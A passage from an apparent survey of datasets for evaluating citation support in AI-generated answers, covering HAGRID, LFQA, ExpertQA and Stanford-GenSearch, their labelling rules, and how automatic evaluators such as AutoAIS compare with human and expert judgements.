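The right-hand column shows how many citations Batista and colleagues judged each sentence should have had. They also trained a classifier to predict the number of citations from sentence features such as length and reading ease. Its median accuracy on the original data was 70.6%. Always guessing "one" would have been right 70.8% of the time, so those features hardly predicted how many citations GPT-3.5 would add. The cleaned version does not record whether the citations support the sentences, so it cannot replace HAGRID's own labels.

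Each surplus citation gives a sentence another chance to fail. If every citation had a 90% chance of supporting its sentence, independently of the others, a sentence with one citation would pass 90% of the time and a sentence with four would pass only 66% of the time. Kamalloo and colleagues found that unattributable answers tended to have more quotes in the prompt, and concluded that models make more mistakes as the number of quotes grows. The rule that every citation must support its sentence may account for part of this, if models cite more quotes when they are given more.

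### When an evaluator follows a different rule

Djeddal and colleagues ran AutoAIS on HAGRID's answers and compared its verdicts with the human labels. Their version checks each cited passage separately and passes a sentence if at least one of them supports it. For an answer with *n* sentences *a*ᵢ, each citing a set of passages *C*ᵢ, the score is

(1/*n*) × Σ max NLI(*c*, *a*ᵢ), with the maximum taken over the passages *c* in *C*ᵢ

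where NLI is 1 if the passage supports the sentence and 0 if it does not. HAGRID's rule would need a minimum in place of the maximum. The lighthouse passages show how far apart the two can be:

| Claim | Cites | HAGRID's rule | AutoAIS, as used here |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lighthouse got electric light in 1931. | A | Pass | Pass |
| The lighthouse got electric light in 1931. | A and B | Fail | Pass |
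| The lighthouse got electric light in 1931 and lost its keeper in the 1980s. | A and B | Fail | Fail |

The last claim fails because neither passage supports all of it alone, even though the two together do. HAGRID's annotators may have been more lenient in such cases than the written rule allows, but the labels do not record which quote caused a failure.

The correlation between AutoAIS and the human labels was only 0.36. Djeddal and colleagues contrast this with the strong correlation that earlier work found on short answers, and take it as a sign that the task is more complex. But the earlier work correlated the scores of whole systems, not verdicts on single answers. The different rules for multiple citations would also lower the correlation, even if every NLI verdict were correct.

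The same mismatch could affect scores in AttributionBench, where Li and colleagues join all the passages that a claim cites into one text. An evaluator that finds support anywhere in the joined text will accept the claim, although a HAGRID annotator may have rejected it because of a surplus quote. Consistent with this, GPT-4 wrongly accepted 23.9% of all the HAGRID examples and wrongly rejected 2.8% when it judged them without first writing out its reasoning. Since half of the examples are unsupported, it accepted almost half of the claims it should have rejected. Li and colleagues trace most errors across their seven datasets to overlooked details, so the citation rule is probably only part of the explanation.

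Someone testing an evaluator on HAGRID can avoid the problem by running the evaluator on each cited quote separately and requiring every verdict to be positive. They can also test only the sentences with exactly one citation, which make up about 70% of the sentences.

### What HAGRID loses by supplying only relevant passages

A search engine that answers questions must first find sources, and it often finds the wrong ones. When Djeddal and colleagues searched Wikipedia for HAGRID's questions, only 48% of the top results were passages that MIRACL's annotators had marked as relevant. HAGRID's own answers don't reflect these retrieval failures.

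To measure how a failed search affects the answers, they also had a small language model with 3 billion parameters answer the questions twice, once from the passages marked as relevant and once from the top two search results.

| Source of the passages | Cited passages that match HAGRID's | Similarity to HAGRID's answers (BLEU) | AutoAIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked as relevant by people | 75.3% | 28.2 | 42.8 |
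| Found by search | 36.2% | 18.4 | 41.9 |

BLEU measures how many short word sequences two texts share. With real search, the citations matched HAGRID's less than half as often and the answers drifted away from the reference answers, but AutoAIS fell by less than one point. The model wrote from whatever it received, so its sentences fitted the wrong passages about as well as they had fitted the right ones. (Some of the unmatched passages may have been good sources too, because MIRACL's annotators looked at only ten per question.)

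An attribution score cannot detect this failure on any dataset, because it doesn't measure whether the answer fits the question. HAGRID's informativeness label could help in principle, but every prompt included relevant passages, so few answers were uninformative. The dataset also has no examples in which a model receives only useless passages and has to decline to answer, or picks the single useful passage out of ten.

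HAGRID's answers also stay close to the wording of their quotes. Kamalloo and colleagues measured this in two ways. Coverage is the share of an answer's words that also occur in the quotes. Density is the average length of the copied run of words to which each word of the answer belongs. Here are both measures for three invented answers, with the lighthouse sentence from BEGIN as the quote ("In 1931 the harbour board wired the Port Ellery lighthouse and put its oil lamps into storage"):

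| Answer | Supported? | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harbour board wired the Port Ellery lighthouse in 1931. | Yes | 100% | 6.8 |
| The harbour board put the Port Ellery lighthouse into storage in 1931. | No | 100% | 2.8 |
| It went electric in the early thirties. | Yes | 29% | 0.3 |

In HAGRID, coverage is mostly between 50% and 100%, while density varies more. Free paraphrases like the one about the early thirties are therefore uncommon, and a good score on HAGRID is weak evidence of how an evaluator would handle them.

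However, copying does not reveal the labels in HAGRID, unlike in the older version of BEGIN. Kamalloo and colleagues compared answers with their cited quotes using BERTScore, and the median score was only marginally higher for attributable answers than for unattributable ones. Both kinds of answer resemble their sources, so an evaluator has to notice what the copied words assert in the answer. This makes HAGRID a harder test than one would expect from its questions, which ask for facts and seldom require reasoning across several passages. All the text is in English and from Wikipedia.

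### LFQA pairs three models with different documents

The questions in LFQA come from ELI5, a set of posts from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", and ask for explanations. One of them is why the benches empty when there is a fight in baseball. Chen and colleagues chose 100 such questions at random and collected answers from three models:

- **WebGPT**, a model from OpenAI with 175 billion parameters, trained to search the web with Bing and to write answers to ELI5 questions from what it finds.
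- **GPT-3.5**, in an earlier version than the one that wrote HAGRID's answers.
- **Alpaca**, a small open model with 7 billion parameters.

The documents in LFQA are short excerpts from web pages, three or four per question and about 100 words each. One set comes from WebGPT and another from people whom OpenAI had asked to answer the same questions using Bing. Chen and colleagues checked both sets for 20 questions. WebGPT's documents contained enough information to answer 17 of them, and the human-collected documents only 10, because people tended to save few excerpts.

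GPT-3.5 and Alpaca were instructed to use information from the documents but were not asked for citations, so crowd workers compared each sentence with the whole set of documents for that question. A sentence therefore cannot fail because of a misplaced citation, and two documents can support it jointly. All three lighthouse claims in the table of rules would pass.

Checking each sentence against all the supplied passages, rather than only those it cites, can raise a score a great deal. In the experiment by Djeddal and colleagues, the small model's AutoAIS score was 42.8 when only the cited passages counted and 80.7 when any passage in the prompt could count. LFQA measures support from the whole set, so an evaluator that does well on it may still be untested on wrong citations.

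Three workers labelled each answer sentence as supported, partially supported or not supported, and the final label was decided by majority vote. They also marked the document sentences that supported it and, for partial support, the words of the answer that were supported. This makes LFQA suitable for checking whether an evaluator bases its verdict on the right part of the evidence.

The finished dataset has 3,857 sentences from six pairings of model and documents. For answers written without documents, the workers used WebGPT's documents as evidence.

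| Model and documents | Sentences | Supported | Partially | Not supported | Number not supported (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, own documents | 649 | 95% | 2% | 3% | 17 |
| GPT-3.5, WebGPT's documents | 659 | 85% | 4% | 11% | 72 |
| Alpaca, WebGPT's documents | 545 | 61% | 7% | 32% | 174 |
| GPT-3.5, human-collected documents | 661 | 73% | 7% | 20% | 132 |
| GPT-3.5, no documents | 896 | 22% | 8% | 70% | 627 |
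| Alpaca, no documents | 447 | 23% | 6% | 71% | 317 |
| All | 3,857 | 59% | 6% | 35% | 1,339 |

Given the same documents, the three models differ by up to 34 points. Chen and colleagues suggest that WebGPT is more faithful to the documents because it was trained on answers with documents. That is plausible, but WebGPT also chose these documents and is 25 times the size of Alpaca, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training.

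### Most of the unsupported sentences come from models that saw no documents

The two pairings in which the model had no documents contribute 944 of the roughly 1,339 unsupported sentences, or about 70%. Of the 2,514 sentences that a model wrote with documents, about 16% are unsupported. The overall figure of 35% combines both kinds of answers, a mixture that no real system would produce.

The mixture also makes the labels easy to predict without reading anything. A rule that accepts every sentence written with documents and rejects every sentence written without them would be right on 79% of the dataset. It would correctly accept about 1,992 supported sentences and correctly reject about 1,043 others, counting partially supported sentences as ones to reject. The T5 model that Chen and colleagues tested, the NLI model behind AutoAIS, was right on about 82% of the sentences, weighting its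 results by group size.

An evaluator is not given information about how a sentence was produced, but may be able to infer it from the style. Chen and colleagues used another language model to measure the answers' perplexity, which is higher when the wording is less predictable. GPT-3.5's answers had a perplexity of 6.1 without documents and 11.6 with WebGPT's documents, perhaps because the model copied rare words from them. An evaluator trained on part of LFQA could learn to reject bland, general statements and accept specific ones.

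This may have helped some of the models Li and colleagues trained, because the training data included LFQA but not HAGRID. The macro-F1 of one model, AttrScore-FLAN-T5, rose from 71.4 to 90.5 on LFQA, but only from 68.6 to 76.6 on HAGRID. Familiar style and familiar labelling rules are both possible reasons for the difference. The LFQA evidence in their test also averages only 141 words, compared with almost 400 in the original document sets.

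Sentences written without documents can be hard to reject. The T5 model's accuracy on them was 77.5% for GPT-3.5 and 82.3% for Alpaca, compared with 78.8% to 91.2% for the four pairings with documents. Workers also agreed on labels slightly less often for the answers without documents. GPT-3.5 and Alpaca had learned a good deal about these subjects, so their sentences often resemble the documents without quite agreeing with them.

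When a model writes from documents, however, a sentence can fail because the model misread them, added to them or combined them wrongly, whereas a sentence written from memory agrees or disagrees with the documents by chance. Mistakes in using the documents are the ones that matter in a search engine that writes answers from its results. To test whether an evaluator catches them, a tester should report results separately for the 2,514 sentences written from documents. The other 1,343, written from memory, are the better match for post-hoc retrieval.

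About 300 of those 1,343 sentences are supported by text the model never saw. A citation to that text would be correct but unfaithful, in the terms of *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024). LFQA is unusual in that its records show which sentences these are.

### The same answer scored against other documents

A sentence that one set of documents supports may have no support in another set on the same question. To measure this on all 271 ELI5 questions in their test set, Chen and colleagues used the T5 model in place of human raters. For an answer sentence *y* and a set of documents *D*, they computed

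*e* = max *c*(*s*, *y*), over all document sentences *s* in *D*

where *c* is the model's estimate, between 0 and 1, that *s* supports *y*. The answer sentence counted as supported if *e* was above 0.03.

They also added two further sets of documents. One contains excerpts from a plain Bing search on the question, and the other contains documents that belong to a different question. These are the results for GPT-3.5, as percentages of supported sentences:

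| GPT-3.5 wrote from | Against human-collected documents | Against WebGPT's documents | Against Bing's documents | Against unrelated documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-collected documents | 65.1 | 38.0 | 20.2 | 3.7 |
| WebGPT's documents | 31.4 | 73.5 | 20.2 | 3.9 |
| Bing's documents | 24.1 | 30.8 | 48.5 | 4.1 |
| Unrelated documents | 26.1 | 33.5 | 23.1 | 5.2 |
| No documents | 27.6 | 34.0 | 24.8 | 4.5 |

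Answers written from WebGPT's documents score 73.5% against those documents, but the same answers score 31.4% against the human-collected documents and 20.2% against Bing's. Against Bing's documents, they score slightly lower than answers that GPT-3.5 wrote without any documents (24.8%).

An attribution score is therefore meaningful only for the evidence used to compute it. If a tester saves a system's answers but not its documents and later retrieves new documents, most of any measured drop in attribution may come from that change. A sentence marked as unsupported in LFQA may also have good support elsewhere on the web.

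The row for Bing also shows that poor search results can lower an attribution score. GPT-3.5 scores 48.5% with Bing's documents, which answered the question in only 9 of the 20 cases that Chen and colleagues checked. When the documents did not help, the model apparently relied on what it already knew, and it ignored unrelated documents almost completely. In the HAGRID experiment, however, the small model's support score hardly changed when the search results got worse, so bad retrieval does not always lower the score.

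The T5 model's figures are closer together than the human ones. People judged 85% of GPT-3.5's sentences supported with WebGPT's documents and 22% without any, while the model's figures were 73.5% and 34.0%. (The human labels cover only 100 of the 271 questions.) The model's method probably helps explain why its first figure is too low and its second too high. It compares the answer with one document sentence at a time, so it misses support that is spread over two. It also takes the highest of many scores and applies a very low threshold, so a single accidental match is enough for it to count a sentence as supported. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold on the same data they used for the test, which slightly inflates the model's measured accuracy.

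### Where in an answer support fails, and why

The last sentence of an LFQA answer is almost twice as likely to be unsupported as the others. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern, even more strongly, in the commercial search engines' answers in Stanford-GenSearch. This may be because closing sentences often generalize or give advice. A tester who labels only the opening sentence of each answer will overestimate how often a system's sentences are supported.

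The answers tend to present information in the same order as the documents, and they draw less on the second half of the documents, except for the very end. In HAGRID, when a prompt contained more than five quotes, GPT-3.5 cited the first three much more often than the rest.

To find out why some sentences lack support, Chen and colleagues read 107 sentences labeled unsupported in answers written with documents. They judged 15 to be annotation errors. For the other 92, they recorded whether the documents contained an answer to the question and what the model had done wrong.

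| Finding | Sentences | Share of the 92 |
|---|---|---|
| The documents did not answer the question | 50 | 54% |
| The model added content that the documents do not mention | 77 | 84% |
| The model combined content from the documents incorrectly | 15 | 16% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because the first finding concerns the documents and the other two concern the model. (The paper gives 72% and 14% for the model's errors, since it divides those two counts by all 107 sentences.)

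An answer can add a true statement that the documents don't support. One question asked how money gets from a buyer's pocket through the stock market to a company. An answer in the sample says that people buy shares through a broker or an online platform, which Alpaca or GPT-3.5 could have learned almost anywhere. The statement is unsupported because the documents explain what shares are but not where to buy them.

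Errors are harder to spot when a model combines information from its documents incorrectly. One model was asked how seismologists tell natural earthquakes from man-made ones. According to its documents, explosions produce larger P waves, relative to S waves, than earthquakes do, but the model attributed the larger P waves to natural earthquakes. Most of the answer's words come straight from the source, as in the BEGIN replies that word-overlap metrics score incorrectly.

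This kind of error accounts for 7 of the 17 unsupported sentences from WebGPT, the model with the best score, but only 8 of the 75 from GPT-3.5 and Alpaca. The numbers are small, but a possible explanation is that a model that keeps closely to its documents adds little of its own, so a larger share of its few errors come from combining copied material wrongly. These are the most relevant cases in LFQA for testing an evaluator on a careful system, and there are very few of them.

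## Answers judged by specialists in their own field: ExpertQA

For ExpertQA, Malaviya and colleagues had the specialists who wrote the questions judge the answers, because a sentence about cancer staging or the rules of evidence is harder to check without expertise. The crowd workers who labelled LFQA could check a sentence about baseball against a few web excerpts without knowing much about the sport. The specialists could also assess things that crowd workers could not, such as whether a professional would trust the source.

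ExpertQA's support labels are unusually hard for evaluators to reproduce. In November 2026, the strongest evaluators on a public leaderboard did only about ten points better than guessing on this dataset.

### From 524 question writers to 2,177 judged answers

Malaviya and colleagues recruited specialists through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. They accepted people with a formal education in a field and at least three years of work in it, and asked each for five questions that had come up at work or that they were curious about. At least two of the five had to describe a hypothetical scenario. The researchers asked for hard technical questions that a single web document might not fully answer.

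One medical specialist described a 48-year-old woman with a tumour of the oesophagus and asked for the stage of her cancer and the recommended treatments. A music specialist asked which exercises to use in a singing class with a teenager who has puberphonia, a voice that stays high after puberty.

In this first stage, 524 people in 32 fields wrote more than 3,000 questions, of which 2,507 remained after a check for coherence and relevance. The paper's abstract mentions only 484 participants, evidently those who also judged answers. Malaviya and colleagues report that around 92% of the question writers judged at least one answer, and 484 is 92% of 524. Together, these participants judged answers to 2,177 questions.

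### Six systems, each with its own questions

GPT-4 generated the answers for every system except BingChat, the Microsoft chatbot labeled New Bing in other datasets. Sphere is a large, fixed copy of web pages.

| System | Where the citations come from | Answers judged | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | Web addresses recalled from memory | 174 | 0% |
| BingChat | Microsoft's own search | 470 | 0.01% |
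| Retrieve-then-read, Sphere | Five passages found before writing | 279 | 37.89% |
| Retrieve-then-read, Google | The top ten results, found before writing | 452 | 22.69% |
| Post-hoc retrieval, Sphere | Five passages found for each finished claim | 403 | 0% |
| Post-hoc retrieval, Google | The top ten results for each finished claim | 399 | 0% |

(The 0.01% for BingChat is probably a proportion, meaning 1%, since a single refusal among 2,507 questions would already be 0.04%.)

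The experts judged 2,177 answers, one per question, so they never judged two systems on the same question. Small differences between systems may therefore come from the questions. Malaviya and colleagues published every system's full set of answers, including those nobody judged, so a tester who wants a direct comparison can label several answers to the same question. The two post-hoc systems reused the text of answers GPT-4 wrote from memory and only added new citations.

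The sample leaves out all refusals, which favours the retrieve-then-read systems. They prompted GPT-4 to say "I don't know" if the passages were insufficient, so they could skip the questions on which they would have cited worst, while the post-hoc systems answered everything. Suppose a retrieve-then-read system finds good passages for 62 of 100 questions, and experts would accept 90% of its claims on those and 40% on the rest. If its answers were equally long, it would score 71% by answering everything and 90% by declining the other 38.

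A program split the answers into sentences, and each sentence became a claim. The average answer has 5.79 claims, for a total of about 12,600. To save money, Malaviya and colleagues limited answers to ten claims, so the dataset provides little evidence about long answers. The program sometimes failed to split lists and tables properly, which left claims that were very long and hard to judge.

### What the experts recorded

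The experts first marked whether the whole answer was useful. Then they judged each claim on five properties:

| Property | What the expert decides | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Does the evidence support the claim? | Complete, partial, incomplete, missing (no citation), N/A (the link does not open) |
| Informativeness | Does the claim help to answer the question? | Four grades, from very relevant to uninformative |
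| Factuality | Is the claim correct? | Five grades, from definitely correct to definitely incorrect |
| Source reliability | Would the expert trust this website? | Reliable, somewhat reliable, not reliable |
| Need for a citation | Does the claim need evidence at all? | Yes, no |

If a claim was only partially supported, the specialists also had to identify the unsupported phrase and give a reason. Finally, they edited the claim and its evidence so that the claim was correct and the remaining references supported it.

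An answer about American criminal law illustrates how these properties come apart. A legal specialist asked whether a court can ever consider direct evidence that someone obtained illegally. The system quoted the Supreme Court's ruling in *James v. Illinois*, that such evidence is inadmissible as proof of guilt. The next claim was "This statement has been reaffirmed in United States v. Havens", with a second citation to the same case as if it were another one. The paper prints this claim without the specialist's labels, but a careful reader might choose these:

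| Property | Plausible label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Partial | Both passages state the rule, but neither mentions *James* |
| Informativeness | A bit relevant | The claim mostly repeats the sentence before it |
| Factuality | Definitely incorrect | The court decided *Havens* in 1980 and *James* in 1990 |
| Source reliability | Reliable | Both websites reproduce the court's opinion |
| Need for a citation | Yes | A lawyer would want to look up the case |

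The passages contain the words "We reaffirm", but those words refer to an earlier ruling. An evaluator that relies on matching words would probably accept the claim anyway.

When a claim has several sources, ExpertQA lets experts mark it "reliable" if at least some of those sources are reliable. Experts judge support from all the sources together, so a claim can be marked both fully supported and reliable even when its support depends on an unreliable source.

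Experts spent an average of 13.83 minutes on each answer, or about 2.4 minutes per claim, including all the judgements and the editing. Under the instructions, they could spend two to three minutes searching the web for factuality alone, so few claims can have been checked thoroughly. They were also instructed to skim long web pages and search them for keywords, which makes it easy to miss support worded differently. At $15 an hour, each judged answer cost about $3.46 before bonuses, or 60 cents per claim.

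### Findings by system and by field

Experts marked about 87% to 89% of the answers that GPT-4 wrote from memory as useful, but only 73% to 80% of those from BingChat and the retrieve-then-read systems. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that irrelevant search results made those answers worse. But the retrieve-then-read systems gave citations that completely supported their claims more often than GPT-4 alone or post-hoc retrieval did, though they left some claims uncited that needed a citation. Google's results led to better answers and citations than Sphere's.

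The links that GPT-4 generated from memory were often broken, which is why its sample is so small. Other links opened pages that did not match the claim.

Attribution was incomplete for 35% of claims in medicine and 31% in law. Medical experts also considered the sources of about 51% of claims unreliable, a problem that a support label would not show. Malaviya and colleagues give WebMD as an example of a site that patients may trust more than doctors do.

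These percentages describe systems from 2023, but the questions can be reused. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) put them to GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even though all three could search the web, 8.2% of the 168,021 links in their answers did not work. The rate ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology, and in medicine it was 17.4% for Claude, 7.1% for GPT-5.1 and 5.3% for Gemini. Rao and colleagues did not check whether the working links support the claims, so these figures are not comparable with the experts' support labels.

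### How AutoAIS compares with the experts

Malaviya and colleagues ran the NLI model behind AutoAIS on the claims before and after training it further on part of ExpertQA. Precision and recall here are for the supported claims, measured against the experts' labels.

| System | AutoAIS score on accepted claims | Precision before training | Recall before training | Precision after training | Recall after training |
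|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| BingChat | 0.32 | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Retrieve-then-read, Sphere | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Retrieve-then-read, Google | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Post-hoc retrieval, Sphere | 0.28 | 0.92 | 0.28 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Post-hoc retrieval, Google | 0.24 | 0.87 | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| All | – | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.91 |

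The first column of numbers measures how often AutoAIS recognises good citations, so retrieve-then-read's large lead does not show that it cites better than the other systems. The column comes from a separate table in the paper, which covers only claims that experts had marked as fully supported and in need of a citation. A perfect evaluator would therefore give every system 1.00. The 0.24 for post-hoc retrieval with Google means that AutoAIS recognised about a quarter of that system's good citations, not that only a quarter of its citations were good.

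Before training, AutoAIS was usually right when it accepted a claim, but it rejected 62% of the claims that experts had accepted. AutoAIS ranked systems fairly well on AttributedQA, which requires similar error rates for all of them. On ExpertQA, however, it rejected 26% of the supported claims from retrieve-then-read with Google and 83% of those from post-hoc retrieval with Google. If experts accepted 70% of the claims from each system, and AutoAIS never accepted an unsupported claim, it would score the first system at 52% and the second at 12%.

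Wording probably explains part of this gap. A retrieve-then-read system tends to reuse the words of its passages, whereas a post-hoc system has no passages to copy from when it writes its answer. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) tested five newer evaluators on 11 datasets, including ExpertQA, and found that all of them tended to reject supported claims that shared few word pairs with the source. On long answers, the evaluators also caught only about half of the unsupported claims that shared many word pairs with the source.

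Training raised recall from 0.38 to 0.91 and lowered precision only from 0.88 to 0.82, which looks like a clear success. But consider what happens for every 100 claims that the experts accepted:

| | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38 | 5 |
| After training | 91 | 20 |

Wrong acceptances rose fourfold, to 20 for every 100 supported claims. The comparison does not include the number of unsupported claims, which is needed to judge whether 20 is a lot. If experts accepted 70% of the claims, there were 43 unsupported claims for every 100 supported ones, and the trained model correctly rejected more than half of them. If experts accepted 80%, there were 25, and the model correctly rejected one in five.

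The trained model's F1 score of 0.86 covers only the supported class, so it doesn't show how many unsupported claims the model catches. An evaluator that accepted every claim would have an F1 of 0.82 if 70% of the claims were supported, and 0.89 if 80% were. Anyone who trains an evaluator on ExpertQA should also report how many unsupported claims it catches.

### Background knowledge

Malaviya and colleagues looked at claims that experts had accepted and AutoAIS had rejected. One claim was that if pool water is too acidic, you can add an alkaline compound such as baking soda or calcium carbonate. The cited passage explains that pool custodians add alkalis to raise the pH and gives baking soda and soda ash as examples, but it does not mention calcium carbonate. The expert knew that calcium carbonate is an alkali and marked the support as complete, while the NLI model required every part of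 the claim to be in the passage.

The instructions allowed this by letting experts assume that the evidence need not spell out "certain common sense facts". But a chemist's common sense includes facts that other people don't know, and AIS uses an ordinary listener as its standard. A reader who has never heard of calcium carbonate could not confirm the claim from the passage. An evaluator that rejects the claim is wrong by ExpertQA's labels, though perhaps not by the stricter reading that Rashkin and colleagues' raters applied.

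### Support spread over several sources

The other typical disagreement concerned claims that need more than one source. For example, BingChat wrote that the radiological signs of fetal death include gas in the fetus or in certain blood vessels, citing one source, and Deuel's halo sign, citing another. The first source calls gas in the fetus an unequivocal sign, and the second lists Deuel's halo sign. The expert accepted the claim, but AutoAIS rejected it. Such claims were especially common in answers from BingChat and the retrieve-then-read systems.

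The experts in ExpertQA judged all the sources for a claim together, but many automatic evaluators check each source separately. The small checking models in *MiniCheck* (2024), like the AutoAIS version that Djeddal and colleagues ran on HAGRID, pass a claim only if a single document supports all of it. *MiniCheck* notes that the documents could be joined instead, but did not find this necessary for the datasets it studied, which included ExpertQA.

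Another option is to split the claim into single facts and check each one. This works for the fetal death claim, where each source covers one sign, but not when a single fact needs two sources. For example, a claim might give George Harrison's age when his album was released, with his date of birth on one page and the release date on another.

| Rule | Two facts, one in each source | One fact that needs both sources |
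|---|---|---|
| Every cited source must support the whole claim (HAGRID) | Fail | Fail |
| One source must support the whole claim (*MiniCheck*) | Fail | Fail |
| One source must support each fact | Pass | Fail |
| All sources together must support the claim (ExpertQA, LFQA) | Pass | Pass |

Recent work has moved towards judging sources together. *Dr.Credit* (2026), a paper on training research agents, includes a prompt that tells a language model to split a claim into its factual parts and judge how well several sources together cover them. In its example, one source gives a launch date and another gives the amount of money raised. Together they fully support a claim with both facts, while the first alone supports it partially. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) also splits sentences into facts and accepts a fact if the cited sources support it together,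 but it checks each citation separately as well.

The separate check is useful because joint judgements, in both ExpertQA and LFQA, do not reveal useless citations. ExpertQA partly remedies this by including the edited evidence next to the original, so a tester can see which sources an expert removed.

The same problem can arise within one long document. Evaluators with a short input limit split the document into chunks and accept a claim if any single chunk supports it. Godbole and Jia ran the same evaluator with and without splitting documents into chunks of 500 tokens (word pieces). With chunks, it accepted claims about long documents 6% less often on average, and it was more likely to switch from accepting a claim to rejecting it if the claim's words came from different chunks.

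Selecting the best sentences first and then joining them does not reliably help either. *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026) found that trained NLI models ranked evidence spanning several sentences less well than a simple measure of text similarity did. The paper suggests this is because the models often score a sentence that supports part of a claim hardly higher than an irrelevant one.

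### Stronger evaluators have not closed the gap

LLM-AggreFact, the test collection that *MiniCheck* introduced, includes about 7,400 claims from ExpertQA, half of them for testing. It scores evaluators by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims that the evaluator accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. An evaluator that guesses or accepts every claim scores 50%.

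*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) lists the six evaluators with the highest averages on its leaderboard in November 2026. They score between 82.7% and 89.2% on LFQA, but only between 59.0% and 60.6% on ExpertQA. The ExpertQA test half has 2,971 supported and 731 unsupported claims, so an evaluator that accepted every claim would agree with the experts 80% of the time. Hobbs and Hinson sell their own checker, which combines three models. It accepts 60.5% of the supported claims and rejects 59.5% of the unsupported ones, while one of the three models alone accepts 70.1% and rejects 51.3%. The combined checker and the single model have almost the same balanced accuracy.

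Evaluators have improved little over time. On the other half of the claims, Godbole and Jia found that GPT-4-turbo, a model from early 2024, accepted 68% of the supported claims and rejected 53% of the unsupported ones, an average of about 60%. A smaller evaluator had the same average, but with the two rates nearly reversed.

The labels probably depend on information that automatic evaluators don't have, since much better models should have improved on that result by now if the difficulty were mainly reading comprehension. The experts drew on knowledge of their field. For answers from BingChat and from GPT-4 used alone, they also opened the live web page in 2023, whereas evaluators work from text that a program fetched from the same address, perhaps incompletely or after the page had changed. This may be why AutoAIS recognised almost none of the good citations from GPT-4 used alone. Some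 labels are also doubtful, since only one person judged each answer. When other experts re-examined 30 disputed claims for *DeepFact* (2026), they agreed with the original label in only two cases.

A low score on ExpertQA is therefore weak evidence that an evaluator is bad. Scores from different papers are also hard to compare because researchers select and group the claims differently.

### What ExpertQA suits

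ExpertQA is the best of the seven datasets for testing an evaluator on specialised material. Each record includes the field and the system, so a tester can report results for medicine separately from history, or for passages separately from bare links. Disagreements between the evaluator and the expert are more informative than the total score, especially for partially supported claims, where the expert notes which phrase is unsupported.

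Experts judged truth and support separately, so testers can also use the data to check whether an evaluator confuses the two. They can select claims that experts considered correct but unsupported and count how many the evaluator marks as supported. A language model may make this mistake by relying on what it learned in training instead of the evidence.

The factuality labels are less useful for testing fact-checkers. Malaviya and colleagues tried FActScore, a method that splits a claim into small facts, searches Google for each and has GPT-3.5 decide whether each fact is true. The F1 score was 0.92 for claims that experts considered correct and 0.12 for the rest. The second group also includes claims the expert was unsure about, so a checker can be marked wrong for accepting a true claim.

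Participants wrote ExpertQA's questions for the study, and a quota for hypothetical scenarios probably makes these more common than in a search engine's logs. The writers were English speakers, mostly from Europe, the Americas and Africa. The answers come from the 2023 versions of GPT-4 and BingChat, so the share of supported claims does not show how well current products cite, and current evaluators also need to be tested on text from current systems.

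Many claims contain several facts, because Malaviya and colleagues found it too expensive to have experts judge smaller units. The swimming pool sentence, for example, covers what to do about acidic water and two compounds that will do it, but it has only one support label. If an evaluator rejects a sentence like that when it is labeled as supported, the label doesn't show which fact caused the disagreement.

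## Answers from commercial search engines: Stanford-GenSearch and AttrEval-GenSearch

The answers in Stanford-GenSearch and AttrEval-GenSearch came from publicly available commercial search engines. The researchers did not build or adjust these systems, as Malaviya and colleagues did for most of ExpertQA, and could not see how they worked. For Stanford-GenSearch, Liu and colleagues had people judge every sentence and every citation in thousands of answers from four products. For AttrEval-GenSearch, Yue and colleagues judged only one sentence from each answer of a single product, but also recorded the type of any error.

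### The questions and engines in Stanford-GenSearch

Between late February and late March 2023, Liu and colleagues sent 1,450 questions to each of four search engines and saved the first answer. The engines were Microsoft's Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and You.com's YouChat. They left out ChatGPT and Google's Bard because neither gave in-line citations at the time.

The last two columns anticipate the results. They are averages over the four engines, in percent, of two scores that the next part defines.

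| Source of the questions | Number | Example | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (real Google queries) | 700 | what does the x card mean in uno | 57.8 | 75.7 |
| WikiHow | 150 | age paper using tea | 52.5 | 78.7 |
| ELI5, posts from before July 2018 | 150 | Why is a circle 360 degrees and not 100 degrees? | 48.5 | 73.2 |
| ELI5, new posts | 150 | where does the deleted data go | 46.0 | 71.3 |
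| Debate topics | 150 | Should controversial opinions be censored on social media? | 47.9 | 70.3 |
| All Souls exam | 150 | What are the functions of fashion? | 44.3 | 67.8 |

The exam questions come from the entrance paper of All Souls College, Oxford, and a language model wrote the debate topics. The engines copied WikiHow articles when given their titles, so the researchers had a model reword the titles as keywords. They submitted the new ELI5 questions as soon as they appeared on Reddit, before a search engine could have indexed the thread. Scores on these questions were only about two points lower than on the old ones.

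Recall depends heavily on the choice of questions. For perplexity.ai, it ranged from 58.1% on new ELI5 posts to 85.3% on Google queries with a short answer in a Wikipedia list.

All four engines received the same questions, which makes them easier to compare than the systems in ExpertQA. NeevaAI is the exception because it gave no answer to 22.7% of the questions. It showed its answers on an ordinary results page, so it could leave one out, whereas a chatbot has to reply.

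### How people rated the answers

The raters were 34 crowd workers who had passed a qualification test. An answer with citations took them about four minutes, in three steps:

1. They read the answer without its citations and rated, on five-point scales, how fluent it was and how helpful and informative.
2. They removed sentences that need no citation. Very few qualify, because the rules require a source for any statement about the outside world, even "The sky is blue". Questions to the user and remarks by the chatbot about itself are exempt.
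3. They compared each remaining sentence with the pages it cites and marked each page as giving full, partial or no support. If a sentence cited several pages, they also decided whether the pages together fully supported it.

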